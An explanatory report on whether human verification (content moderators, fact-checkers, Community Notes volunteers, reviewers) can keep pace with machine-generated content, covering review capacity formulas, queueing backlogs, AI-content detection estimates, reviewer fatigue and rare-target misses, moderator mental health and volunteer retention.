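# Can human verification keep pace with machine-generated content?

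## What human verification involves and how its capacity is measured

Human verification is people checking whether a piece of content is accurate, permitted or safe, or whether a machine has done what its users wanted. Social media moderators, fact-checkers, patent examiners, journal referees and programmers who read each other's code all do this work. Generative AI has made the things they check much cheaper to produce, but checking them still takes a person's time. Whether people can keep pace is now a practical question for anyone who trains or oversees AI systems.

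Developers rely on human judgement throughout a model's life. During training, people compare or grade the model's outputs, and the developer uses the grades to adjust it. Once the model is in use, people investigate behaviour that an automated monitor has flagged. When its output reaches the public, moderators and volunteers check the resulting posts, images and papers. All of this takes human time, which is limited. Ellis (2026) reported in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* that OpenAI had screened tens of millions of records of its coding agents' work in five months. About 1,000 of them raised alerts that called for human review.

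Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that this rule presupposes reviewers with enough capacity to scrutinise what they approve. In *Execution and Evaluation*, the economist Gan (2026) separates execution, which produces a first version of something, from evaluation, which determines whether that version is fit for use. Cheaper execution can immediately increase the number of first versions, but the number of qualified evaluators stays the same. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise notes that a fleet of agents that writes more code does not add capacity to review it.

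### The path of one item through review

A Facebook post that may be bullying someone enters review when a user reports it or a classifier (a model that sorts content into categories) flags it, according to *QUEST*, an account by Facebook's own researchers (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021). Two reports at different times create two review jobs for the same post, so a count of jobs can overstate the number of items, meaning separate things to check.

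Software then selects posts for human review. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) divides this selection into three decisions: whether a post stays up for now, whether a person should see it at all, and which waiting post the next free reviewer gets. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) compares the process to medical triage. One model clears most of the content that looks safe, and another sorts the rest into queues by suspected violation.

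A reviewer then opens the post and finds it harmless, passes it to a colleague or takes action against it. One reviewer's decision on one item is a judgement. Many items need several judgements, which the platform combines into a final outcome, called a verdict. The simplest way to combine them is by majority vote. Facebook built a statistical system called CLARA that estimates which mistakes reviewers tend to make and accounts for them when combining their judgements.

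After the verdict, the platform removes the post, labels it or leaves it alone. The author may appeal, which takes more reviewer time. Some items return to reviewers without an appeal. Facebook, for example, pauses certain video review jobs and reopens them later to check that nothing harmful has appeared since. Reviewers' decisions also become training data for the classifier, so the posts they see today affect which posts it can recognise later.

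### How Community Notes works

Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on X (formerly Twitter), runs through similar stages with volunteers. X launched it in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) reports that volunteers need six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and a clean record to join. They start by rating other people's notes, and may write their own once enough of their ratings have matched the notes' eventual outcomes. A writer attaches a short note to a post, usually with a link to a source, and other users rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A bridging algorithm estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings and approves the note only if raters who usually disagree both like it, so a large majority from one camp is not enough.

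Every note begins with the status "Needs More Ratings". It can then move to "Currently Rated Helpful", at which point X shows it to everyone beneath the post, or to "Currently Rated Not Helpful". Mohammadi and colleagues found that 87.7% of notes from the programme's first four years remained at "Needs More Ratings". *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the think tank R Street Institute, explains that some of these notes have too few ratings, while others have plenty of ratings but support from only one side. More rater time would settle many of the notes with too few ratings, but it might do little for those with one-sided support.

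On X, the author of a post can also appeal a note by requesting additional review. Meta runs a similar programme on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, different contributors review the note after an appeal, and it stays visible in the meantime. The note's status locks two weeks after publication.

### Throughput, coverage, latency and agreement

Throughput is the number of verdicts a review system reaches per day. In R Street Institute's data, people and AI accounts wrote 423,915 notes between September 2025 and 23 March 2026, and 57,639 of them received a verdict. That is about 2,080 new notes and 280 verdicts a day.

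Coverage is the share of items needing a check that get a verdict. For those notes it was just under 14%. This figure leaves out misleading posts on which nobody wrote a note, so it measures coverage of notes rather than coverage of misleading posts, which is harder to count.

Latency is the time from an item's publication to its verdict, but published figures often measure from a later point. Facebook's "turnaround time" starts when a job enters the queue. R Street Institute measures from when someone writes the note, after the post has already been circulating, and finds a median of about six hours. The mean in the same data is over 20 hours because a minority of notes wait very long.

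Agreement is how often reviewers reach the same judgement on the same item. Raw percentages flatter it. Two reviewers who each remove a random 10% of posts, without reading any, will agree 82% of the time (both remove 1%, both keep 81%). Statistics such as Cohen's kappa correct for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

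The two careless reviewers score zero. High agreement does not guarantee accuracy, because reviewers can make the same mistake. When agreement is low, it takes more judgements to reach a trustworthy verdict.

### The capacity formula

The maximum throughput of a review system follows from four numbers:

V = N × h × 3600 / (t × r)

Here V is the number of verdicts per day, N the number of reviewers, h the productive hours each reviewer works per day, t the seconds per judgement and r the number of judgements per verdict. With 1,000 reviewers, six productive hours a day, 60 seconds per judgement and three judgements per verdict, V is 120,000. Doubling either t or r halves V.

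The formula's inputs are hard to estimate. Makhijani and colleagues report that productive hours often fall short of total working hours, and that Facebook divides its reviewers' time between enforcing rules and labelling data to train models. Time per job there ranges from a few seconds to many minutes. N is not a single pool, because reviewers can work only on jobs that match their skills, so a spare Portuguese speaker can't help with the Hindi queue. Judgements on items that never reach a verdict also count towards r. The notes in R Street Institute's data drew about 33.6 million ratings, or roughly 580 for each verdict. V is therefore an upper limit that real systems will usually fall short of.

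The number to set against V is A, the daily number of items that need a check. If A is larger than V, coverage cannot exceed V/A. Naito states the same constraint in hours: the volume of submissions multiplied by the time each one requires must not exceed the reviewer time available. Gan adds machine checking. If machines can do a share m of the checking unaided, and people cannot keep up with the rest, then

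share checked = m + (1 − m) × V/A

In Gan's illustration, machines check 20% of the content and people have time to check half of the rest, so 60% gets checked. When the volume doubles, the share falls to 40% because people can still check only the same amount. Volume doesn't affect the share only where a mechanical check can do the entire job.

The amount of content that needs checking, A, depends on what counts as needing a check. Lykouris and Weng cite Facebook's figures for spring 2023, about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers. That is around 130,000 posts per reviewer per day, or a sixth of a second per post in a six-hour day. No one could review posts that fast, so A has to be a small, selected fraction of what arrives, and any error in the selection carries over into A.

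### When arrivals exceed capacity

Suppose a team can reach 100 verdicts a day and 110 items arrive. The backlog grows by ten items a day, reaching 300 after a month and 3,650 after a year. A new item at the back of the queue then waits more than five weeks. The backlog won't level off unless arrivals fall or capacity rises. Overtime can clear it, but it starts growing again once the overtime ends.

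Waiting times get worse well before that point because items arrive unevenly. Makhijani and colleagues simulated the transfer of one queue to a team in Texas. The team's available time stayed at 1,660 hours while its work rose about 3%, from 1,601 hours to 1,653. Utilisation, the share of available time spent on jobs, rose from 96.4% to 99.6%. Average turnaround went from 189 seconds to 1,343, about seven times as long, because the team's slack shrank from 59 hours to seven and left it almost no room to recover from a busy spell. In standard queueing models, the average wait near full capacity grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − utilisation). A system that needs fast verdicts therefore has to keep A some way below V and pay for reviewers who are sometimes idle.

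In practice, no organisation lets a backlog grow forever. An organisation can drop items, let them wait, or have reviewers spend less time on each one. It can drop items by, for instance, raising the score at which a classifier sends a post to a person. The harm from letting items wait varies a lot between them. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) treats the harm from a queued post as proportional to the views it gathers, which nobody knows in advance. Shorter reviews are the easiest response to miss, because a smaller t raises V on paper.

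Patent examination offers some evidence of how hurrying affects review. Naito cites research showing that when promotions reduced the hours examiners had for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. The evidence from academic publishing is weaker. Gan finds that ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, has maintained about four reviews per paper since 2021 as submissions grew, but the reviews have become shorter since 2022 and reviewers report less confidence in them. Short reviews can still be good, so these findings are far from proof that quality dropped.

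Naito also shows why an overloaded institution may not notice the problem. Suppose 5% of items are bad, and reviewers catch 90% of those when 1,000 items arrive, so they catch 45 and miss five. If the volume doubles and reviewers rush, they might catch only 60%, which means they catch 60 and miss 40. The institution records more catches than before but can't see that misses have increased eightfold.

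### Three goals that need different amounts of work

The capacity needed depends on what the review is for. For example, there might be 100,000 items a day, again with 60 seconds per judgement and three judgements per verdict.

To catch every bad item, people have to judge all 100,000. That takes 5,000 hours a day, or about 830 reviewers at six productive hours each, and both figures rise in proportion to volume. Reviewers would still miss some bad items because they make mistakes, so their recall, the share of bad items they catch, stays below 100%.

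Catching only the most harmful items takes much less reviewing, provided that someone can tell in advance which ones they are. Facebook's researchers use a measure called review value, which weighs the harm a review is likely to prevent, given the post's severity and predicted views, against the effort of reviewing it. Meta orders the notes it offers to raters partly by how recent and how viral the underlying posts are. If the worst 2% of items accounted for most of the harm, 17 reviewers could cover them, but a dangerous item with a low score would never reach a person. Reviewing the worst-looking items is also not always the best use of a reviewer's time, because software can remove some blatant violations without help. Lykouris and Weng argue for sending people the posts on which the software is most likely to be wrong.

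Estimating the error rate takes the least work, because people check only a random sample. The sample size depends on the precision they want and very little on total volume. Checking 1,000 items takes 50 reviewer-hours and gives the error rate to within about three percentage points, whether the total is 100,000 items or 100 million. Rare problems need larger samples. Hate speech made up 0.10% to 0.11% of content views on Facebook in the third quarter of 2020, so a sample of 1,000 views would have contained about one example.

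Checking a sample lets reviewers estimate how many errors there are, but it leaves the errors outside the sample in place. Reviewing only the items that software ranks as most harmful can't replace sampling, because the results don't show how many bad items are ranked lower.

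## How much machine-generated material there is to check

To count machine-generated material, researchers sample what gets published and then decide which of it a machine made. The second step is harder because most AI output carries no reliable label. Researchers rely on detectors, software that looks for patterns AI systems tend to leave in text, sound or images. Detectors wrongly flag some human work and miss some machine work, so the accuracy of a count depends on how well researchers correct for both errors.

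### Web pages

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest count of web text. It sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of regular web snapshots, and estimated that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

To measure false positives, they ran their detectors on snapshots from before 2022, when language models wrote almost none of the web and nearly every flag was therefore a mistake. The main detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. On test texts known to come from AI, it caught about 72% of the English ones and only 36% of the others. The simplest correction for such errors is:

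true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (share of AI text caught − false positive rate)

Visokay and colleagues built the same logic into a larger statistical model. Their estimate was 17% for pages without English and 33% for English-only pages. The 17% figure depends heavily on the correction, which is based on test texts generated by models from 2023.

In Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) applied the same detector to the same archive and found signs of AI authorship in only 10% of English pages. They didn't correct for the detector's errors, but that explains little of the gap. With 1% false positives and 72% of AI text caught, the correction raises 10% to about 13%. More of the gap probably comes from the teams' score thresholds for counting a page as AI-written, and from the fact that Visokay and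 colleagues excluded pages under 500 characters. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues also compared the detector with a commercial one. The two agreed on 96% of pages, but kappa, which discounts chance agreement, was only 0.61.

Both figures cover old and new pages together, and the share among new ones is much higher. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, though only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing firm Graphite, puts the share at about half of new English articles in early 2026, based on the average of three detectors' results on 55,400 articles. Each detector wrongly flagged under 2% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed under 2% of the AI articles that Graphite generated as a test. Graphite didn't test them on AI drafts that people had rewritten, which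 may be harder to recognise. Even half is far below the 90% of online content that Europol expected AI to generate by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, found that 20.9% of sites in 2026 snapshots consisted mostly of machine-written text, up from 2.0% in late 2022. The 20.9% is a lower bound, since the free detector they used misses text from the newest models. They counted whole websites because a detector that errs on single pages can still be right about most of a site. Judging 15 pages per site reduced false positives to 0.12%. A false-positive rate that low matters when machine text is rare. If 50 sites in 1,000 are machine-written, a detector that catches all 50 but also flags 1% of the human-written sites will flag about 60, and about one in six of those will be human-written.

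### Music

Streaming services see every track that arrives, so they can publish daily counts. The French service Deezer was receiving about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in June 2026, according to its *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). On peak days, these made up more than half of all uploads. The broadcaster Alan Cross reports that more than a third of Apple Music's monthly uploads are entirely AI-generated.

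Deezer's detector looks for traces, usually inaudible to people, that music generators leave in the audio. By Deezer's own figures, it misses about two in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human ones. Those rates may not hold for a new generator whose traces the company has never analysed. Deezer tagged 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025, and its *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) gives a running total of 42 million by August 2026. The increase implies nearly 118,000 a day in 2026, well above any daily count the company has published. Deezer may also have scanned older tracks in its catalogue, which could explain the gap.

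### Social media posts, video and code

The web studies leave out most social media because crawlers can't reach pages behind a login and many posts are too short for text detectors. In a test that He and Govindan cite, their detector missed 4% of AI texts that were 256 tokens (word fragments) long and 20% of those that were 128 tokens long. The web studies don't measure code either, but a count of machine-written code would be a poor measure of how much checking is needed, because a change to a program needs review whoever wrote it.

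For images and video, the best evidence comes from posts that people have already challenged. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) uses Community Notes from 2021 to January 2026 on posts that users considered misleading. AI-generated material was the subject of 16.3% of about 66,000 notes on images and 12.8% of about 86,000 notes on videos. The researchers sorted the posts with keywords and a vision-language model, and their labels for AI-generated material matched a manual check 91% of the time for images and 87% for videos.

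Most of the rest was real material with a misleading caption, which takes much less work to make. It accounted for 60% of the image notes and 76% of the video notes. AI-generated pictures and video account for about 1.2% of all 1.8 million notes on misleading posts, including those on text. The true share is probably higher, because the team could not retrieve deleted posts and volunteers can't challenge a fake they don't notice.

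AI-generated posts were disproportionately likely to go viral. Chrysidis and colleagues called a post viral if its likes, reposts and replies put it in the top 1% for its month. AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among viral posts as among noted image posts overall, which would make them roughly a quarter of the viral ones. For video, the ratio was 1.25. Most of this engagement came from likes, while miscaptioned posts drew relatively more replies and reposts.

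A platform can't get a fuller count just by running a detector over every picture. On images from these posts, the most accurate of six systems, GPT-5-mini, caught 55% of the AI-generated ones and wrongly flagged 15% of the real ones. If 5% of a platform's images were AI-generated, about five in six of the images it flagged would be real. Detectors also become outdated. RINE, a specialised detector, caught 75% of the AI images from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025.

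### Why total volume overstates the task

A, the number of items that need a check, is what remains of the total after several reductions:

A = volume × share seen × share new × share checkable

Each share applies to the items left after the previous one. If a million items arrive, 10% of them reach an audience, half of those make a claim nobody has checked, and 20% of that half contain something a reviewer could find false or harmful, then A is 10,000.

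Much AI material has almost no audience. Fully AI-generated tracks get 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, partly because the company removes them from recommendations. Deezer judged up to 85% of those streams in 2025 to be fraudulent, so genuine listening to these tracks may be below 0.5% of all streams. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* finds that AI generated 14% of the articles that rank in Google. He and Govindan find a similar figure, 13.6%, for mostly machine-written sites in Bing's results.

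Machine-generated material can reach many people even if it gets only a small share of attention. About two-thirds of He and Govindan's searches returned at least one mostly machine-written site in the top 20 results. Deezer (2026) found at least one fully AI-generated track in the playlists of nearly 57% of the 53,000 people who joined the service in October 2026.

Concentrated attention reduces the amount of material to check, as data from Visokay and colleagues illustrate. They estimate a page's exposure as the share of time someone clicking links at random would spend on it. Across all their snapshots, the best-connected 0.001% of domains held 4.2% of pages and 30.2% of exposure, while the least-connected 90% held 38% of pages and 21.3% of exposure. In August 2026, 11.6% of pages on the best-connected domains contained AI text, compared with 27.5% on the least-connected.

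A web of 100,000 pages would have about 490 AI pages on the best-connected domains and 10,450 on the least-connected ones. If AI pages get the same exposure as their neighbours, the first set receives 3.5% of all exposure and the second 5.9%. If each verdict takes three 60-second judgements, reviewers need 24 hours for the first set and 520 for the second. An hour spent on the first set therefore covers about 13 times as much exposure, although the second set has the larger total audience. These exposure figures assume random clicking, which only approximates real reading.

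Repetition further reduces the amount people must check. If 10,000 accounts post the same false picture, reviewers need to check it only once, and software can apply their verdict to every copy it recognises.

Other AI material contains little to check. The least-connected 99% of domains account for 79% of the growth in AI pages since the end of 2021. These domains belong mostly to small businesses, local organisations and individuals, such as a dog-walking service in Louisville and a pizza restaurant. An AI-polished description of a dog-walking service seldom needs fact-checking. The detectors measure only whether AI was involved in a page, not whether the page contains errors.

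### What pushes the load back up

Making content easier to generate raises some of the shares in the formula as well as the volume. Matching software reduces each file to a short fingerprint and compares it with those of items that already have a verdict. A simple fingerprint changes if a single word or pixel changes. Better ones tolerate small edits, but a model can reword a claim completely or draw a new picture of the same invented event. If someone publishes 1,000 versions and the software recognises 90% of them, 100 still reach reviewers as new items. Writing that many versions by hand used to take enough work to discourage most people.

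Software may immediately recognise an old photograph with a new caption, but a fact-check of the previous caption doesn't show whether the new one is true.

When many people see the same false post, fact-checkers only have to check it once. Personalised content removes this saving. If a chatbot writes a different message to each of a million people, the total exposure is the same as for one post with a million views, but there are a million items to check. Ranking by views would put all of them at the bottom of the queue. The recipient may be the only person able to report a message, and web crawlers never collect it. None of the counts above includes this material, so its volume is unknown.

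The third change is that checks take longer on average. A long, fluent document used to take hours to write, so reviewers could treat visible effort as weak evidence of care and quickly dismiss work that was plainly careless. Suppose a reviewer gets 1,000 submissions, rejects half after ten seconds each and spends ten minutes on each of the others. That takes about 85 hours. If every submission is well written and needs the full ten minutes, the total rises to about 167 hours. Journals and software projects face this problem because they accept work from strangers. Surface quality no longer helps much in music either. In a survey of 9,000 people for Deezer (2025), 97% couldn't tell fully AI-generated songs from a human-made one.

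### Growth rates

Deezer's daily count of AI-generated uploads has grown the fastest of the series in the table. StereoNET's *AI music now accounts for half of Deezer uploads* gives 10,000 tracks a day for January 2025, and Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily* gives 60,000 for January 2026. The count reached 90,000 in June and was the same in October. Growth in the table is calculated from each series' start and end points.

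| What was counted | Earlier | Later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tracks uploaded per day (Deezer) | 10,000, January 2025 | 60,000, January 2026 | 500% in a year |
| The same | 60,000, January 2026 | 90,000, October 2026 | 50% in nine months |
| Share of sites that are mostly machine-written (He and Govindan) | 2.0%, late 2022 | 20.9%, early 2026 | about 100% a year |
| Share of web pages with AI text (Visokay and colleagues) | about 11%, January 2025 | about 24%, August 2026 | about 60% a year |
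| Notes on AI-generated images on X (Chrysidis and colleagues) | 3,822 in 2024 | 5,520 in 2025 | 44% in a year |
| AI share of new English articles (Graphite) | 49.6%, early 2025 | 49.9%, early 2026 | almost none |

When the AI-generated share of articles is flat, as in Graphite's series, the number to check still grows if the total number of articles does. Across the web as a whole, the share of pages with AI text rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

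None of these series measures A directly. The notes on X probably come closest, because each was written by a person who thought the post misleading enough to write about. But their growth also depends on how many volunteers were writing notes, and it looks steeper than it was because older posts have had more time to disappear from the data.

If the amount of material to check grew by 44% a year, a team of 100 reviewers working at the same speed would have to grow to about 300 within three years to keep checking the same share of it. At 100% a year, it would need 800. If people had been checking every AI track at Deezer, a team of 100 would have had to grow to 600 during the first year of the company's counts.

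## How fast reviewers work and how long they last

A team that can't hire fast enough to match this growth has to get more verdicts from each reviewer. How many verdicts a reviewer can give depends on how long each one takes, and on how many hours a day and how many months or years the reviewer can do the work well.

### Time per judgement

Paid moderators often have to decide on a post within 10 to 30 seconds, sometimes thousands of times a shift, according to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025). In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) simulated reviewing tweets at a more cautious pace of 100 an hour, or 36 seconds each. They cite workloads of 600 to 800 items a day per moderator.

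People speed up with practice. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), participants chose one post from each of 15 pairs. They averaged 31.7 seconds on the first pair and 13.2 seconds on the last, so a short trial with new reviewers would overestimate t, the time per judgement.

Using the median time per case instead of the mean leads to the opposite error, overstating how fast reviewers work. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, found that specialists in England spent a median of 36 seconds on each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays), but a mean of 69 seconds because some cases took much longer. A rate calculated from the median would be 100 cases an hour, almost double the true rate of about 52.

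Rating a Community Note carefully means opening the source and comparing it with both the note and the post, which usually takes minutes. Volunteers can skip notes that need this much work. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) cites evidence that raters are less likely to rate notes on claims that take more effort to research.

A professional fact-check usually takes hours and can take days. The fact-checker has to trace the claim, consult records or experts and write up the evidence. Members of the International Fact-Checking Network, an industry body, must document each check well enough for others to replicate it.

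Few organisations do fact-checking. The Duke Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active projects in 116 countries, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. Ten projects opened in 2025 and more than 30 stopped. Of the 141 organisations covered by the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report* (2026), 62% had ten or fewer full-time employees and 38% had cut staff during 2025.

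The survey's size bands suggest that organisations average about 14 full-time employees, assuming 40 for those in the top band. That would make roughly 6,000 people across all 437 projects. If half of them check claims and each check takes a working day, they finish about 3,000 checks a day worldwide, which is about as many posts as four or five moderators judge in a day.

### Accuracy over a long session

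In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. They detected fewer of these jumps after the first half hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

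Mackworth's observers couldn't control how fast the signals came, and missing one harmed nobody. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues looked for the same decline in real work, using records from a trial in which 360 specialists examined mammograms from 1,069,566 women. About 1% of the women had cancer. Two specialists independently examined each woman's images, setting their own pace and taking breaks when they chose. The researchers compared cases by how many cases the specialist had read since their last break of at least 20 minutes.

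The share of cancers that specialists detected did not change over 200 consecutive cases. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% by the 200th case, because they raised fewer false alarms. Their time per case also fell, from 74 seconds to 55. In one arm of the trial, the two specialists read each batch in opposite orders, and both still became faster and recalled fewer women, which suggests that harder cases at the start of each batch did not produce the pattern.

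Fatigue could still be a problem in content moderation. Moderators working to a quota may be unable to slow down or stop when they need to, and the mammography data are weak evidence about the end of an eight-hour shift. A Norwegian study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite found a small drop in cancer detection, about 5% over the first 100 cases. In the English results, however, the specialists were slower and raised more false alarms just after a break, which is a reason not to impose frequent breaks on reviewers who control their own pace.

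### Why reviewers miss rare items

Reviewers also miss a larger share of bad items when such items are rare. Researchers typically test this by asking people to search for a letter T among many Ls and varying how often a T is present. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that making targets rare can by itself raise the share missed from 10% to between 30% and 40%.

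Signal detection theory offers two possible explanations: people may become worse at telling targets from other items, or they may demand more evidence before reporting one. It measures these separately:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of targets a person catches, F is the share of harmless items the person wrongly flags, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means the person is better at telling targets from harmless items, and a higher c means the person needs stronger evidence before flagging an item. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, c rose by 1.80 standard deviations, while d′ did not change reliably. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably either. Shifts tended to be larger in smaller studies, so the true rise in c may be smaller.

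Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of bad items and wrongly flags 10% of good ones, which gives a d′ of 2.56. With the same d′ but a stricter standard for flagging, the reviewer might catch 65% and wrongly flag 1.5%. Among 1,000 items of which ten are bad, the stricter standard cuts total errors from 100 to about 18 and raises accuracy from 90% to 98%. An employer who scores reviewers on overall accuracy would reward this change, even though the reviewer would miss three or four bad items instead of one.

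Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They tracked mind wandering in 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that it was the main reason people missed the rare ones. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from scores alone because, as Klein and Feltmate point out, someone who stops paying attention makes fewer correct detections and fewer false alarms, which can look like a stricter standard.

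Several obvious ways to stop people missing rare targets have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, including pairing people up and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) planted known targets throughout the task and told people after each one whether they were right. People then missed fewer rare targets, but the benefit for each kind of target depended on how often the researchers had planted it. If this holds for moderation, planting known hate speech in a queue may do little to help reviewers spot a new type of scam.

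Tonneau and colleagues estimate that only 0.29% of tweets are hateful, so anyone reading tweets at random would face the rare-target problem. Software that sorts tweets by likely hatefulness helps. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top-scoring 3.2%, so roughly one in 22 tweets in that group was hateful. But the problem still appears in experiments when targets are that rare.

Moderation differs from searching for a T because hatefulness is a matter of degree, and moderators may never learn whether they judged a post correctly. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments in which people sorted borderline material without feedback. As clear examples became rarer, participants began to include milder ones in the category. Moderators might therefore remove too many harmless posts rather than miss harmful ones.

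### Moderators' mental health

Lynda Ouazar moderated for TikTok, which in 2025 announced plans to lay off hundreds of its London moderators. In *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, Elton (2026) reports her account of reviewing terrorist material, child sexual exploitation, self-harm and animal abuse.

In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. On standard questionnaires, 26% scored above the cutoff for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 48% scored above the cutoff for depression.

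They also compared 19 American moderators with 26 data labellers and technical support workers of similar age, income and education. In clinical interviews, three of the moderators and none of the others had a current mood disorder. Eleven of the 19 moderators had a past diagnosis of major depression, compared with seven of the 26 other workers. Five moderators had scored above the questionnaire's cutoff for PTSD, but only one met the interview criteria for current PTSD, so the questionnaire may overstate how common it is. The groups were small, and nobody had assessed the moderators before they started the job, so the work may not have caused the difference.

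Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 of about 200 moderators at one company, so their results are unlikely to reflect only the most distressed staff. On the CORE-10, a psychological distress questionnaire, 24% scored in the moderate-to-severe range, compared with 17% of students in an earlier study. The moderators' mean score was 10.7, compared with 4.7 in a general population sample. Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher than those who saw it less often.

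This suggests that limiting exposure would help. But Gauthier and colleagues found no reliable link between moderators' symptoms and how many hours a day they spent on distressing content. They suspect that employers' caps had left too little variation to detect one, since most moderators reported about four hours or less. Neither team compared moderators with and without a cap.

Attempts to ease the strain on reviewers have had mixed results. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which blurring and filters reduced negative feelings without making moderators less efficient. It also cites an experiment in which moderators saw cute or awe-inspiring images during breaks, and the experienced ones reported more stress afterward. *HateBuffer* (2025) tested software that softens the wording of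 hate speech. Reviewers took longer with the softened text and were no less fatigued on the study's measures.

Evidence for counselling is also weak. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering, but their general distress was not significantly lower. Savio and colleagues, who work for the outsourcing company TaskUs, followed 311 of its moderators during a resilience programme the company offered them. Secondary traumatic stress stayed at about 21 on a scale from 10 to 50, and burnout rose slightly from 17.5 to 18.0.

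Without a control group, Savio and colleagues couldn't show whether the programme had prevented a larger rise. The 131 moderators with data from the third survey had an average burnout of 16.9 at the start, compared with about 18.0 for the other 180. The results may look better because moderators with more burnout were less likely to remain in the data. The researchers don't know how many of the 180 had quit.

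The moderators Spence and DeMarco surveyed had been in the role for an average of 21 months. Almost half had been there a year or less, and only 4% more than five years. These figures don't measure turnover, because a company that has recently grown will have many newcomers even if few people leave. An earlier survey by the same researchers found a much longer average of 52 months.

People who test AI systems may face similar strain. *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes the work of red-teamers, who get models to produce harmful material and document it.

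### Why volunteers stay or leave

Most volunteers give far less time than paid staff. *Towards a Better Modqueue* (2024) cites an estimate that Reddit's volunteer moderators together worked at least 466 hours a day in 2020, which equals about 78 reviewers each working six productive hours a day.

Community Notes relies on many more people, each working for much less time. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues count about 605,000 people who write or rate notes in a month. Dividing the number of ratings in R Street Institute's data by that figure gives around eight ratings per person per month. At two minutes per rating, each person contributes about a quarter of an hour a month, and together they do the work of roughly 900 full-time reviewers.

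Far fewer people write notes, about 40,000 in a given month. Since 2024, the top 1% of authors have written 36% of helpful notes. Newer authors are leaving sooner. Of those who wrote their first note in early 2023, 46% were still active a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in late 2024.

One possible reason is that most authors never see their notes published. Comparing all published authors with all unpublished ones can't test this, because people who write better notes may also be more committed. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues therefore compared authors whose notes scored just above and just below 0.4, the helpfulness score above which the bridging algorithm generally publishes a note. Chance largely decides which side of the line these notes fall on, so the two groups of authors should be similar in other ways.

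They compared about 10,000 first-time authors whose notes scored within 0.065 of the threshold. They left out notes within 0.01 of it because X lets a published note slip to 0.39 without removing it. They also adjusted for other notes that had been public for a time but ended below the threshold. About 69% of authors just below the threshold wrote another note. Publication raised that share by an estimated 9.6 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −3.3 to 23.5, so the true effect could be zero or large.

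In May 2025, an outage briefly hid all notes on X, and the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level. Visibility may therefore matter to many volunteers, though some may have stopped because they thought the programme itself had broken down.

Mantzarlis argues in Indicator, an online publication, that AI-written notes could weaken this motive. AI accounts can write notes but can't rate them, so more notes compete for the same raters and a smaller share of human notes may get published. The estimate from first-time authors suggests a small effect. If AI notes halved a newcomer's chance of publication from 10% to 5%, the share who write again would fall by about half a percentage point, or by 1.2 points at the top of the confidence interval. Retention was already falling before X admitted AI writers in mid-2025.

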